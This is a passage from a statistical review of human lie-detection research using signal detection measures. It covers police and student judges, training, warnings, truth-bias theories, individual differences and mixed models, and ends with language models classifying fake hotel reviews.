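| Students, video, told that half are false | 54% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Police, video, told that half are false | 47% | 50% | −0.08 | 0.04 |

The police accepted 65% of the confessions, compared with 55% for the students, and their extra errors came from accepting false confessions. Together with the earlier result on denials, this suggests that officers doubt denials and believe confessions because they expect suspects to be guilty, not because they are suspicious of speakers in general.

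Removing the picture from the videotaped confessions raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.6 or 0.7 among both police and students, and hardly changed bias (c). Telling a new group of judges that half of the confessions were false reduced c among the police from 0.42 to 0.04, but raised their d′ only from below zero to about zero, which is chance. Their bias towards guilt therefore does not explain why they could not tell true confessions from false ones. They also remained more confident than the students.

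The differences in d′ between police and students are less certain than the differences in c. There were only five confessions of each kind, so one or two unusually persuasive liars could push d′ below zero. The 42% accuracy of the officers who watched the videos was also not significantly different from chance. More experienced officers discriminated less well and leaned further towards guilt, but this is a correlation among 57 people. Kassin and colleagues suspect that police training directs attention to useless visual signs such as slouching and averted eyes. Relying on useless signs would bring d′ down to zero but would not normally make it negative.

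### What training changes

Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 experiments comparing trained judges with an untrained control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy on lies and truths separately, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and accuracy on truths by 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero.

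Trained judges caught more lies and, on average, became no less accurate on truths, so their d′ must have increased. If training had only made them more suspicious, their accuracy on truths would have fallen.

These effects are measured in standard deviations of scores across judges, as "accuracy d" is, so we can convert them to d′ and c only roughly. The average experiment had about 20 statements. If 10 were lies and 10 were truths, chance alone would give accuracy on each type a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. An effect of 0.42 would then be about 7 points, and an effect of 0.06 about 1 point. The table adds gains converted this way to Bond and DePaulo's averages for untrained judges.

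| | Accuracy on lies | Accuracy on truths | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All training | 54% | 62% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Training to recognise lies | 56% | 61% | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Training to recognise truths | 51% | 74% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Accuracy varies between real judges by more than chance alone would produce, so the gains in percentage points may be somewhat larger. The direction of the changes does not depend on the exact figure. Training raises sensitivity, and it also moves the criterion towards whichever answer the course teaches people to look for. The near-zero average effect on accuracy for truths hides this shift because it combines opposite results. Of the 11 experiments, six found significantly higher accuracy on truths after training and three found significantly lower accuracy.

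The last two rows are based on six and four experiments, and their courses differed in what they taught as well as in their aim. All the courses on recognising truths taught people to assess the content of a statement, such as its detail and coherence. Across the full set of experiments, courses on verbal content had the largest effect on overall accuracy (0.65), compared with 0.19 for feedback on right and wrong answers. The advantage in the last row may therefore come from teaching better cues, not from teaching people to look for truths.

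An experiment by the psychologist Jaume Masip and colleagues, described by Hauch and colleagues, isolated the shift in criterion by teaching one group of judges worthless signs of lying and another group worthless signs of honesty. The first group became much more likely to answer "lie" and the second much more likely to answer "truth", while untrained judges did not shift. Nothing in the lessons could improve d′, so training can change people's verdicts considerably without teaching them any valid signs.

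The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Published experiments found an average effect of 0.37 and unpublished ones 0.20, which suggests that disappointing results are less likely to be published. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average. Even if d′ is 0.42, as estimated, an unbiased judge would be right only 58% of the time on an equal mix of lies and truths.

### Warnings and squinting

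Warning judges, without teaching them how liars behave, is a simpler way to raise suspicion. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, recalls that he and Steve McCornack tried this in 1990 to counteract the harm that truth bias does to accuracy. Their warnings reduced the bias without eliminating it, and they proposed at the time that a moderate level of suspicion is best. In 2011 Kim and Levine tested that idea against a simpler one, that suspicion makes judges more accurate on lies but less accurate on truths. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 judges, who watched interviews in which people denied cheating. The results fitted the simpler idea better, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

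This pattern would be expected if c fell and d′ stayed the same. The unchanged overall accuracy is only weak evidence of a shift in criterion, because a moderate bias hardly affects it when d′ is low. The opposing changes in accuracy on lies and on truths are much better evidence.

In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) asked some judges to squint while watching a speaker, which was meant to induce distrust, and others to open their eyes wide, which was meant to induce trust. In a pilot study with 24 people, those who squinted at photographs of faces rated them as less trustworthy. The researchers expected distrust to make people think more deliberately and so rely on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

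In the first experiment, 93 students each watched eight people deny stealing $100 and rated how deceptive each person seemed, from 1 to 7. Students who widened their eyes rated liars as more deceptive than honest speakers, with averages of 4.22 and 3.27. Those who squinted rated honest speakers as more deceptive (4.15, against 3.27 for liars). In the second experiment, 54 students each watched one silent video. Students who squinted again rated honest speakers as more deceptive than liars (5.31 against 3.19). Students who widened their eyes or received no instructions did not rate liars and honest speakers significantly differently.

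The ratings can be used to tell a change in sensitivity from a change in bias, even though they do not provide hit and false-alarm rates. A judge who only becomes more suspicious should give higher ratings to both liars and honest speakers. In the first experiment, the average rating over all speakers was 3.71 with squinting and 3.75 with wide eyes, so squinting did not increase suspicion overall. The difference between liars and honest speakers changed sign, as if d′ had become negative. In the second experiment, squinting raised ratings overall compared with wide eyes, but the difference between liars and honest speakers reversed too.

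Levine doubts the finding. People usually do slightly better than chance, but the reversals in these experiments were very large, at 0.89 and 2.09 standard deviations. The mistaken beliefs concern behaviour such as smiling, blinking and looking away, which is roughly as common in honest people as in liars, so judges who rely on it should perform at chance, not far below it. Levine adds that some honest people habitually seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, so an experiment with few speakers can produce unusually high or low accuracy.

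In their reply, *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) distinguish suspicion from distrust. A suspicious person is unsure of the speaker's motives, while a distrustful person expects them to be bad. They argue that experiments on suspicion therefore cannot contradict theirs. They also point out that one of the mistaken beliefs misleads judges, because people think liars move their hands more when they actually move them less. In the second experiment, 28% of participants mentioned hand movements.

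That belief is too weak to explain the result. According to an earlier meta-analysis cited by Hauch and colleagues, liars move their hands and fingers less often than honest speakers, by 0.38 standard deviations. A judge who relied only on hand movements and always took more movement as a sign of lying would have a d′ of about −0.38, far from −2. Levine's point about unusual speakers doesn't fully explain the result either, because both groups in the first experiment watched the same eight videos and reached opposite conclusions. The second experiment had only about nine people for each combination of instruction and speaker type, and four videos in all. Until someone repeats these experiments with many more speakers, they are weak evidence that distrust reverses people's ability to detect lies.

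### Three explanations of truth bias

Most of the manipulations described so far moved the criterion, but they do not explain why untrained, unwarned judges lean towards belief. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people in ordinary conversation usually do not ask themselves whether a statement is honest. They accept what others tell them until something, such as an implausible claim or a known motive to lie, makes them think of deception. Levine considers this default advantageous because most people are honest most of the time and being deceived is usually not very harmful.

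Levine's favourite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, not 54%. In signal detection terms, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both be near zero. On Levine's account, these participants never made a decision about honesty, so it would be misleading to say they weighed the evidence against a very strict criterion. Asking "Is this person lying?" in a laboratory is itself a trigger, so the people who answer have already left the default state.

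The adaptive lie detector account in *ALIED* (Street, 2015) proposes that people prefer evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or an obvious contradiction. When that evidence is weak, they rely on what they know about the situation in general. Most statements in daily life are true, so a guess of "truth" is usually right. People who expect to hear lies should lean towards "lie" for the same reason. On this account, people have no default judgment. The same process produces both truth bias and lie bias, and either bias should shrink as the evidence about the statement improves.

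Bond and DePaulo propose a third explanation, a double standard in which people judge other people's lies more harshly than their own. According to Street and Masip (2015), in *The Source of the Truth Bias*, this explanation includes the idea that people imagine liars as tormented by shame and guilt, and therefore visibly nervous. But most lies are minor and easy for the liar to excuse, so few liars show the torment that judges expect, and judges believe them. This also explains the finding that people who badly want to be believed look dishonest even when they are telling the truth, since they are nervous too.

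The three explanations partly concern different situations, since truth-default theory is mainly about people who have not thought of deception and the other two are about people who have to give a verdict. A person could accept most statements without reflection, as Levine holds, and still use expectations about the situation when asked for a judgment, as Street holds.

### Expectations and processing time

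Experiments can test the explanations by changing how many people judges expect to lie. If the lean towards belief is an informed guess, it should change with that expectation. When the police officers were told that half of the confessions were false, their c fell almost to zero, as this explanation predicts. The officers' opposite leans on denials and confessions also fit Street's account better than a general readiness to believe people. Neither result refutes truth-default theory, because all of these judges already knew that some statements might be lies.

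Street's doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection* (2013), tracked judges' answers during each statement and compared people with different beliefs about the proportion of lies. In later presenting his theory, Street cites this line of work as evidence that people who expect lies lean towards "lie" from the earliest moments. This is evidence against the Spinozan account, the strongest version of the default idea, which holds that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. If they had to overcome that initial belief, the lean towards "lie" should appear later.

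Street also argues that truth bias is a response to uncertainty, because it shrinks when judges may answer "unsure". But in one experiment in Street's thesis, adding that option increased the truth bias because people answered "lie" less often. At least some of the "unsure" answers in that experiment would therefore otherwise have been "lie" rather than "truth".

Some psychologists attribute truth bias to quick, intuitive thinking, which slower analysis can correct. Earlier experiments seemed to support them, because judges trusted speakers less as they heard more of their statements. Street and Masip examined this decline with 83 students, who watched 12 speakers each answer three questions and gave a verdict after every answer. The share of "truth" verdicts fell from 61% after the first answer to 56% after the second and 54% after the third. With people's usual low sensitivity, these shares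 correspond to a c of roughly 0.28, 0.15 and 0.10. Measured sensitivity did not change.

Street and Masip showed half of the students the three answers in reverse order, to test whether the speakers looked less honest as the interview went on. These students still became less trusting as they moved from the end of the interview to its beginning, so the cause lay in the judges and not in the speakers' behaviour. Across three experiments, the decline in trust was unrelated to how much time the judges had to think. Making repeated judgments was enough to reduce their bias toward believing the speakers. A fourth experiment suggested that the bias depends on whether judges find the statement internally consistent.

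If disbelief takes extra effort, people under heavy cognitive load should find it harder to call a statement a lie. Street cites a 1997 experiment in which suspicious judges gave about as many "lie" verdicts under a heavy load as under a light one. That counts against Levine's claim that doubt requires cognitive effort, if the claim applies to each verdict. Levine could reply that the effort goes into becoming suspicious, and these judges were suspicious already. To test truth-default theory properly, researchers need to study people who have no reason to think about lying, and find out what they believe without asking whether anyone lied.

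One problem for the adaptive account is that people do not always rely on the best evidence they have. In an experiment that Street discusses, judges who knew a speaker's incentives could identify lies almost perfectly. When they also saw the speaker's behaviour, which added little useful information, their accuracy fell to just under 80%. Street replies that incentives and behaviour are both evidence about the particular statement, and that his account does not say how people combine several such pieces. The result therefore does not refute the account, but the account cannot predict this important kind of error.

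### When a lean towards belief is rational

Whether people adapt sensibly to their situation depends on what the best criterion would be. In the earlier example with 5% lies, it depended only on the base rate and d′, because the aim was to be right as often as possible. When the two kinds of error differ in cost, the formula multiplies the share of honest statements, P(truth), by the cost of a false alarm, and the share of deceptive statements, P(lie), by the cost of a miss:

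c = ln[(P(truth) × cost of a false alarm) / (P(lie) × cost of a miss)] / d′.

Suppose 90% of statements are true and both errors are equally bad. The fraction is then 9, and its logarithm is about 2.2. For a judge with a d′ of 0.24, about average for people, the best c is about 9. That puts the threshold nine standard deviations beyond the midpoint between the curves. No statement will reach it, so this judge should always answer "truth". For a judge with a d′ of 2.4, the best c is only about 0.9. That judge would catch 61% of the lies, wrongly accuse fewer than 2% of the honest speakers, and be right about 95% of the time.

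This agrees with Street's claim that people should rely less on general expectations when they have good evidence about the statement. It also shows that judges in the laboratory do not follow the best policy very closely. With a d′ of 0.24, even a judge who expected 60% of the statements to be true should answer "truth" about 95% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's judges did so about 57% of the time. Their c of 0.17 would be best only if they thought that 51% of the statements were true, or if they expected more truths but cared much more about missing lies than about making false accusations. If they expected 90% of the statements to be true, a miss would have to matter between eight and nine times as much as a false accusation.

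Judges may instead answer "truth" about as often as they expect to hear truths. This habit would bias their answers in the right direction, but much less than the bias that gives the most correct answers. The 50–50 instruction in the confession experiment cannot distinguish this habit from an ideal policy, since both would produce equal numbers of "true" and "false" verdicts. An instruction that 80% of the statements were true would distinguish them easily. Street claims only that people use limited information reasonably well, not that they find the best policy.

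The harm from a wrong judgment can also offset a high rate of lying. Suppose three quarters of the suspects who deny a crime are lying. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, an investigator with a d′ of 0.24 should disbelieve every denial. If accusing an innocent suspect is three times as harmful as believing a guilty one, the two factors cancel out and the best c is 0, meaning no bias either way. So an experiment that finds a response bias among police officers can't show by itself that the bias is irrational, because that depends on how often suspects lie and what happens to them after the judgment.

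Judges who overestimate their ability will set the wrong criterion even if they know the base rate and how serious each kind of error is. If 90% of statements are true, a person with a d′ of 0.24 who believes it is 2.4 will choose a c of about 0.9. Among 1,000 statements, this person will catch 21 of the 100 lies and accuse 135 of the 900 honest speakers. That makes them right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who believes everyone.

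## Differences among judges and speakers, and the models that account for them

The average d′ of 0.24 and the average c of about 0.17 describe whole groups of judges watching whole sets of speakers. They do not show whether all judges are about equally bad at detecting lies or whether a few experts are mixed in with people who are guessing. They also do not show whether all the liars in an experiment are slightly detectable or whether there are a few whom nobody believes. The basic model assumes that judges are interchangeable and that speakers are too. Dropping that assumption hardly changes the averages, but it changes where the errors seem to come from and how certain the averages are.

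### How much people really differ

Identical judges would get different scores by luck. On a test of 16 statements, a typical length in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points from luck alone, so one judge could easily score 38% and another 69%.

In a later meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, corrected for this kind of luck. Luck and real differences both add to the variance of the scores, so in its simplest form the correction is a subtraction:

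variance of real differences = variance of scores − p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the average score, as a proportion, and n is the number of statements each judge assesses.

Levine et al. analysed data from 50 people who judged one another's answers. Each person gave four false answers and four true ones, made about 390 judgments and was the subject of about 390. With that many judgments, luck alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points, so subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points for real differences in ability. Accuracy calculated for each speaker had a standard deviation of 8 points, and luck explains very little of that.

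Bond and DePaulo corrected four measures in this way. *Ability* and *credulity* describe judges, while *detectability* and *credibility* describe speakers.

| Measure | Definition | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | Share of statements the judge classifies correctly | 0.80 points |
| Judge credulity | Share of statements the judge calls true | 5.13 points |
| Speaker detectability | Share of judges who are right about the speaker | 5.49 points |
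| Speaker credibility | Share of judges who believe the speaker | 11.58 points |

Judges hardly differ in ability. Their accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, or about 0.04 in d′, so most would score between 53% and 55% on a test with unlimited items. They differ more in how readily they believe people, but the largest differences are in how believable speakers are. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, a 2018 study that used the same four measures, also found no individual differences among judges, whether they heard a native or a foreign language.

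The differences among judges are so small that a test of ordinary length can't identify the better ones. Each judge would have to assess almost 3,900 statements for even half of the variance in scores to reflect ability. An employer who gave applicants a 16-item test and hired the top scorers would be choosing them almost entirely by chance.

### The search for expert lie detectors

Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported in 2004 that they had found 29 "wizards" of deception detection. An article from the University of San Francisco, where O'Sullivan taught, describes wizards as people who detect lies from video at least 80% of the time on average. Charles Bond and A. Uysal argued in 2007 that chance can explain these results. The abstract of their paper appears in Improbable Research's *Detecting Who Is Or Isn't A Lie Detection Wizard* (2014).

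Chance alone could produce wizards. Suppose 10,000 people, each with a 54% chance of being right about any statement, take a test of ten statements. About 890 of them will get at least eight right. If those 890 take another such test, about 79 will pass again, and about seven will pass a third. These seven will have scored at least 80% on three tests in a row without being better at the task than anyone else. To judge whether a particular group of wizards is real, we therefore need to know how many people the researchers tested to find them.

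The small standard deviation for ability that Bond and DePaulo found rules out large differences among ordinary judges, but it is compatible with a very small number of real experts. If one judge in a thousand were 80% accurate and all the others were 54% accurate, the standard deviation would be about 0.8 points, which matches their estimate.

There is some evidence for such experts. In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in their first assessment. They may have learned something about how prisoners lie from working with them. O'Sullivan held that expertise is specific in this way, with police officers better at detecting lies about theft and therapists better at detecting lies about emotion.

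In a comment on the 2008 meta-analysis, O'Sullivan objected that its conclusion does not extend to experts judging high-stakes lies. Students judging trivial lies would have little chance to show a skill that depends on experience and on the liar's fear of being caught. In their reply, Bond and DePaulo did not accept the objection. Their 2006 data also count somewhat against it, because experts did no better than non-experts on the same statements and motivated liars were no easier to detect. But motivation in a laboratory is much weaker than a suspect's fear of prison. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review of high-stakes deception, cites research in which some professional groups and individuals beat chance, but describes the typical professional as mediocre and sometimes overconfident.

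### Speakers who seem honest

Some speakers seem honest whether or not they are lying, and others always seem dishonest. Researchers call this *demeanor bias*. Levine et al. call a speaker matched if their demeanor fits their actual honesty, as when an honest person seems sincere, and mismatched if it doesn't. Judges' accuracy can fall well below 50% when speakers are mismatched.

Suppose a speaker's credibility is one standard deviation above average, so that about 69% of judges believe what the speaker says. Those judges will be right if the speaker tells the truth, but if the speaker lies just as convincingly, only the other 31% will be right. The judges' ability and threshold are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the experimenter told the speaker to lie.

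In most experiments each speaker makes one statement, so the results depend on which speakers happen to be lying. With 16 speakers, half of them lying, differences in credibility alone give average accuracy a standard deviation of 11.58/√16, or about 2.9 points. Adding judges does not reduce it, because they all watch the same speakers. The true standard deviation between studies in the 2006 meta-analysis was about 4.5 points, so the choice of speakers could explain roughly two fifths of the variance that remained after Bond and DePaulo removed sampling error.

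*Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* cites a finding that demeanor explained up to 98% of the variance in detection accuracy. That figure describes how accuracy varies from one set of speakers to another. It does not mean that demeanor helps people detect lies, because demeanor as defined here is the same in liars and honest speakers. Experimenters can remove most of its influence by recording a lie and a truth from every speaker, because a believable speaker then raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies by about the same amount.

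### A few transparent liars

Levine argued in 2010 that people beat chance only because a few liars are very bad at lying. On this account, most lies are undetectable, but nearly everyone catches these *transparent* liars. This would explain why average accuracy is slightly above 50% and why judges hardly differ in ability.

We can calculate how many transparent liars the account needs. Let τ be the share of liars whom everybody catches, and suppose judges treat the remaining liars exactly as they treat honest speakers. The hit rate is then

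H = τ + (1 − τ) × F.

The average rates from the 2006 meta-analysis, H = 0.4755 and F = 0.3866, give τ = 0.145. Judges would therefore get these average results if about one liar in seven were transparent and the rest were undetectable.

Two bell curves with a d′ of 0.23 also give exactly those results. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate fix only one point on the ROC curve, and both models' curves pass through it. The models differ in what they predict would happen if the judges became stricter or more lenient.

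| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, two bell curves | Hit rate, transparent liars | d′ calculated from the transparent-liar rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 1.30 |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 0.54 |
| 39% | 48% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 70% | 77% | 74% | 0.13 |

The areas under the two curves are 0.56 and 0.57, so even the AUC would barely distinguish the models. The models differ much more at a strict threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies and the judges accuse only 1% of the honest speakers, which means nine false accusations. The judges would catch about two liars in the bell-curve model and 15 in the transparent-liar model.

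The choice of model also affects the advice to judges. If the model assumes bell curves and a d′ of 0.24, a judge who hears mostly honest statements does best by believing everyone. If it assumes that a few liars are transparent, the judge does better by accusing those few and believing everyone else.

The last column of the table shows how a change in threshold can look like a change in ability. If some liars are transparent, judges who become more trusting will have a higher d′, even though they are no better at telling lies from truths. An experimenter who compared warned and unwarned judges using one pair of rates for each group could mistake this shift in threshold for an effect on sensitivity.

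A mixture of transparent and ordinary liars also spreads the evidence for lies more widely than the evidence for truths. A common way to allow for this is the *unequal-variance* model, which keeps both curves normal but gives the lie curve its own standard deviation, σ. If the truth curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the lie curve has mean μ, then

z(H) = [μ + z(F)] / σ.

Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. If the slope is 1, the curves are equally wide and d′ is the same at every threshold. But with a μ of 0.3 and a σ of 1.35, the usual formula gives a d′ of 0.22 at a false-alarm rate of 50% and 0.55 at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Estimating the slope takes at least two points, so researchers need confidence ratings or judges who use different thresholds. Zloteanu and Vuorre suggest an unequal-variance model for experiments in which judges rate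 honesty on a scale.

In *round-robin* experiments, everyone judges everyone else. Levine et al. cite an earlier one that found evidence for a single transparent liar, and their own, larger data set allows a rough test of whether a few people tell all the transparent lies. If about a seventh of the 50 people could never lie successfully, others would judge those people with about 84% accuracy and everyone else with 50%. Accuracy across speakers would then have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the transparent lies were instead scattered at random among the speakers, the standard deviation would be about 6. The observed figure was 8, which does not fit well with the extreme view that a few people are hopeless liars and everyone else is undetectable. Some lies may be easy for everyone to spot without the same people always telling them.

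### Calculating d′ and c for speakers

The formulas for d′ and c can also describe speakers. Wright and colleagues counted how often others answered "lie" when a given speaker was lying and when that speaker was honest. A speaker's d′ measures how easily others can tell the speaker's lies from truths, so a good liar has a low d′. The speaker's c measures credibility, the tendency of others to believe the speaker whether or not the speaker is lying.

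The 51 participants sat in groups of five or six and took turns to argue for an opinion for about 20 seconds. Each speaker gave a true or a false opinion, as instructed on a card, and the others wrote down "truth" or "lie". The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge won prizes of £50. Accuracy was 54.1%, almost exactly the usual figure, but the judges correctly identified 57% of the lies and only 51% of the truths. They answered "truth" only 46.7% of the time, perhaps because the game made lying an obvious possibility. Their mean c was −0.09, which by the formula is a slight lean towards "lie", consistent with their answers. The paper's text mistakenly describes a negative value as truth bias.

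The judges' mean d′ was 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and the speakers' was 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Wright and colleagues describe these individual differences as large, but much of the variation must be due to chance. A judge in a group of five assessed 40 or 80 statements, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation in d′ of about 0.40 with 40 statements and 0.28 with 80.

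The main finding was that better liars were also better at detecting lies, with a correlation of −0.35 between a person's d′ as a speaker and as a judge. Wright and colleagues call this a "deception-general" ability and found it unrelated to IQ or measures of emotional intelligence. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, found the association again in another group experiment. But the earlier round-robin experiment that Levine et al. cite found no evidence of it.

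The correlation of −0.35 is also hard to reconcile with Bond and DePaulo's estimate for judge ability. If real differences in d′ have a standard deviation of only 0.04 and the observed scores have one of 0.42, almost all the variation in the scores is noise, and we should not expect any other measurement to correlate with them more strongly than about 0.10. Either people differ much more in ability in face-to-face games than when they watch recordings, or the correlation is partly luck. With 51 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to −0.08, even if we ignore that members of a group affect one another's scores.

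### A model with judges and speakers in it

Most researchers calculate d′ for each judge and then average the results, which treats all speakers as if they were the same. Zloteanu and Vuorre instead recommend a *mixed model*, which estimates the averages together with the differences among judges and among speakers.

The starting point is a table with one row for every judgment. One column records whether the judge said "lie", as 1 or 0. Another, x, records whether the statement was a lie, as +½ for lies and −½ for truths. A *probit regression*, which predicts the z-score of a probability, then relates the two columns:

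z(probability of saying "lie") = −c + d′ × x

The right-hand side is −c + d′/2, or z(H), for a lie and −c − d′/2, or z(F), for a truth. Their difference is d′ and their average is −c, as in the basic formulas, so the regression has slope d′ and intercept −c. So far the model gives the same answer as pooling everyone's judgments.

The next step lets judges differ. Judge j gets a personal adjustment to the criterion, aⱼ, and another to sensitivity, bⱼ. The last step adds an adjustment for each recording, sₖ, which is positive if recording k tends to look like a lie to everyone:

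z(probability of saying "lie") = −(c + aⱼ) + (d′ + bⱼ) × x + sₖ

Statisticians call these adjustments *random effects*. The model assumes that each set of adjustments follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and it estimates the standard deviations from the data.

Under this assumption, the model attributes part of a judge's unusual score to chance and moves the estimate towards the group average. It moves the estimate further if the judge assessed few statements or if the other judges are very similar to one another. The judge in the earlier example, with 9 hits and 2 false alarms, had a d′ of 1.16 by the basic formula. A rough calculation with the model's estimates of the variation among judges reduces it to about 0.4.

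In the synthetic data, with 106 judges and 40 videos, Zloteanu and Vuorre estimate d′ at 0.00 (95% interval −0.35 to 0.38) and c at 0.27 (0.08 to 0.47). These judges clearly leaned towards "truth", but they may have been moderately better than chance at detecting lies, moderately worse, or no different from chance.

The width of the interval for d′ comes almost entirely from the videos. In Zloteanu and Vuorre's notebook, a version of the model without video effects gives an interval of only about ±0.09, roughly a quarter as wide. That version treats the 4,240 judgments as evidence about lies in general, when they are evidence about 20 particular lies and 20 particular truths. The videos' adjustments have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the average difference between 20 lies and 20 truths has a standard error of

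0.58 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.18.

This gives an interval of about ±0.36 however many judges take part. Zloteanu and Vuorre suggest recruiting more judges to make results more reliable, but in this example only more videos would narrow the interval for d′ much.

More judges do help in comparisons between groups that watch the same videos, because the peculiarities of the videos largely cancel out. In the notebook, judges who received bogus training had a d′ of 0.08 (interval −0.34 to 0.50). Their d′ was 0.30 higher than that of untrained judges, and the interval for this difference was narrower (0.04 to 0.56). An experiment can therefore give fairly good evidence that one group is more sensitive than another without showing whether either group is better than chance.

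### What averaging does to d′

Pooling judges with different thresholds makes d′ slightly too small, as mentioned earlier, because the variation in their thresholds acts like extra noise in the evidence. If σ is the standard deviation of the criteria and everyone has the same sensitivity, then

pooled d′ = true d′ / √(1 + σ²).

Bond and DePaulo's figure for credulity corresponds to a σ of about 0.13, which lowers d′ by less than 1%. Differences in credibility among speakers, with a σ of about 0.30, lower it by 4%. Together they lower it by about 5%, so an average d′ of 0.24 should be corrected to about 0.25. Even the larger differences among videos in the synthetic data would lower d′ by only about 14%. Averaging has therefore not hidden any substantial ability to detect lies. A mixed model is useful mainly because it estimates the uncertainty more realistically.

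### Short tests and perfect scores

Rates of 0 or 1, for which d′ has no finite value, are common in very short tests. If judges with the average hit and false-alarm rates each assess four lies and four truths, about 27% of them will have at least one such rate. With eight of each, about 3% will.

Leaving these judges out loses data and excludes anyone with a perfect score. The usual corrections keep them, but the resulting d′ depends heavily on the length of the test. If a judge makes no mistakes on four lies and four truths, the two corrections described earlier give a d′ of 2.30 and 2.56. With 20 lies and 20 truths, they give 3.92 and 3.96. These values reflect the length of the test, and none is an upper limit on the judge's ability.

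A mixed model needs no such correction, since it combines each judge's answers with information about the others. But it would also underestimate a real wizard who took a short test. If ability is assumed to be normally distributed, an isolated expert is very unlikely, so the model would attribute most of the expert's score to luck until the expert had judged many more statements.

### How many speakers an experiment needs

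Levine et al. used their round-robin data to simulate experiments of different sizes, each at least 10,000 times. When 500 judges assessed a single speaker, average accuracy varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. When one judge assessed 500 speakers, which gives the same number of judgments, the standard deviation was 3.2 points. Doubling the judges to 1,000 with a single speaker reduced the standard deviation only from 6.2 to 6.0.

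They recommend at least 500 judgments in total, and at least 20 speakers with 50 judges to keep the result within 10 points of the average. They also advise readers to be wary of accuracy below 45% or above 65% from only a few speakers. Results may vary more in other studies than in the simulations. Each speaker in the simulations both lied and told the truth, so differences in credibility mostly cancelled out of accuracy. In the more common design, where each speaker only lies or only tells the truth, those differences would add to the variation.

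The simulations did not show the same advantage for the "truth" rate. In these data, judges varied slightly more than speakers in their "truth" rates, with standard deviations of 9 and 8 points, whereas Bond and DePaulo found that speakers varied about twice as much as judges. Researchers who want to measure truth bias therefore need a reasonable number of both.

### What a change in c cannot show

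Even with many judges and speakers, c alone cannot show whether judges differ in how much evidence they require or in how the evidence looks to them. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that c changes in the same way in both cases, although its usual name, the criterion, suggests only the first.

Witt and colleagues use the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails than with inward-pointing ones. A hypothetical observer has to call lines of 5 cm and 7 cm "short" or "long". Perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observer says "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6 cm. If outward tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer, the observer will say "long" to 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones. If the tails do not change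 how the lines look, but the observer lowers the threshold to 5.2 cm, the percentages are the same. In both cases, d′ is 1.67 and c is −0.67. Witt and colleagues simulated both cases and got similar values of d′ and c from each.

Highly motivated speakers have a similar effect in lie detection, because they look less honest whether or not they are lying. The ambiguity remains even if everyone watches the same speakers. Police officers who call more denials false than students do may require less evidence of guilt, or they may see more signs of guilt in the same behaviour. c cannot distinguish these explanations. Witt and colleagues suggest using other kinds of evidence, such as indirect measures of what people perceive.

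They make an exception for effects that change how the signal looks but not the noise. Such effects, they say, appear in d′, and c reflects only the decision. That is not quite true of c as defined here, because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when either curve does. If lies become more obvious while truths look the same as before, d′ rises and c falls by half as much, even if the judge keeps the same threshold. The false-alarm rate is a better guide to the threshold in this case, since it changes only if the threshold moves.

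In the training experiments, accuracy on truths hardly changed, so trained judges accused honest speakers about as often as untrained judges did. The estimated c fell from 0.17 to 0.10 after training, but this doesn't necessarily mean that judges became more suspicious. We would expect such a fall if training made lies more noticeable and left the threshold where it was.

The mixed model cannot remove the ambiguity about c. It estimates how much each recording differs from the average recording, but sets the average difference to zero. If the speakers in all 40 videos of the synthetic example looked unusually honest, their shared credibility would be included in the intercept, and therefore in the c value of 0.27.

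## Language models as judges of human statements

Researchers have given language models the same task as human judges, which is to read a statement and answer "lie" or "truth". The models nearly always receive only text. One model can judge hundreds of statements under the same prompt, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate describe a single judge instead of an average over many people.

### Similar accuracy for different reasons

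In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested eight models, the newest from 2025, on 200 hotel reviews. Half of the reviews were genuine, and paid writers had invented the rest. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The table shows the models' results with a neutral prompt, which asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, beside Bond and DePaulo's averages for people. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the two accuracies in each row.

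| Judge | Truths correct | Lies correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86% | 53% | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 33% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
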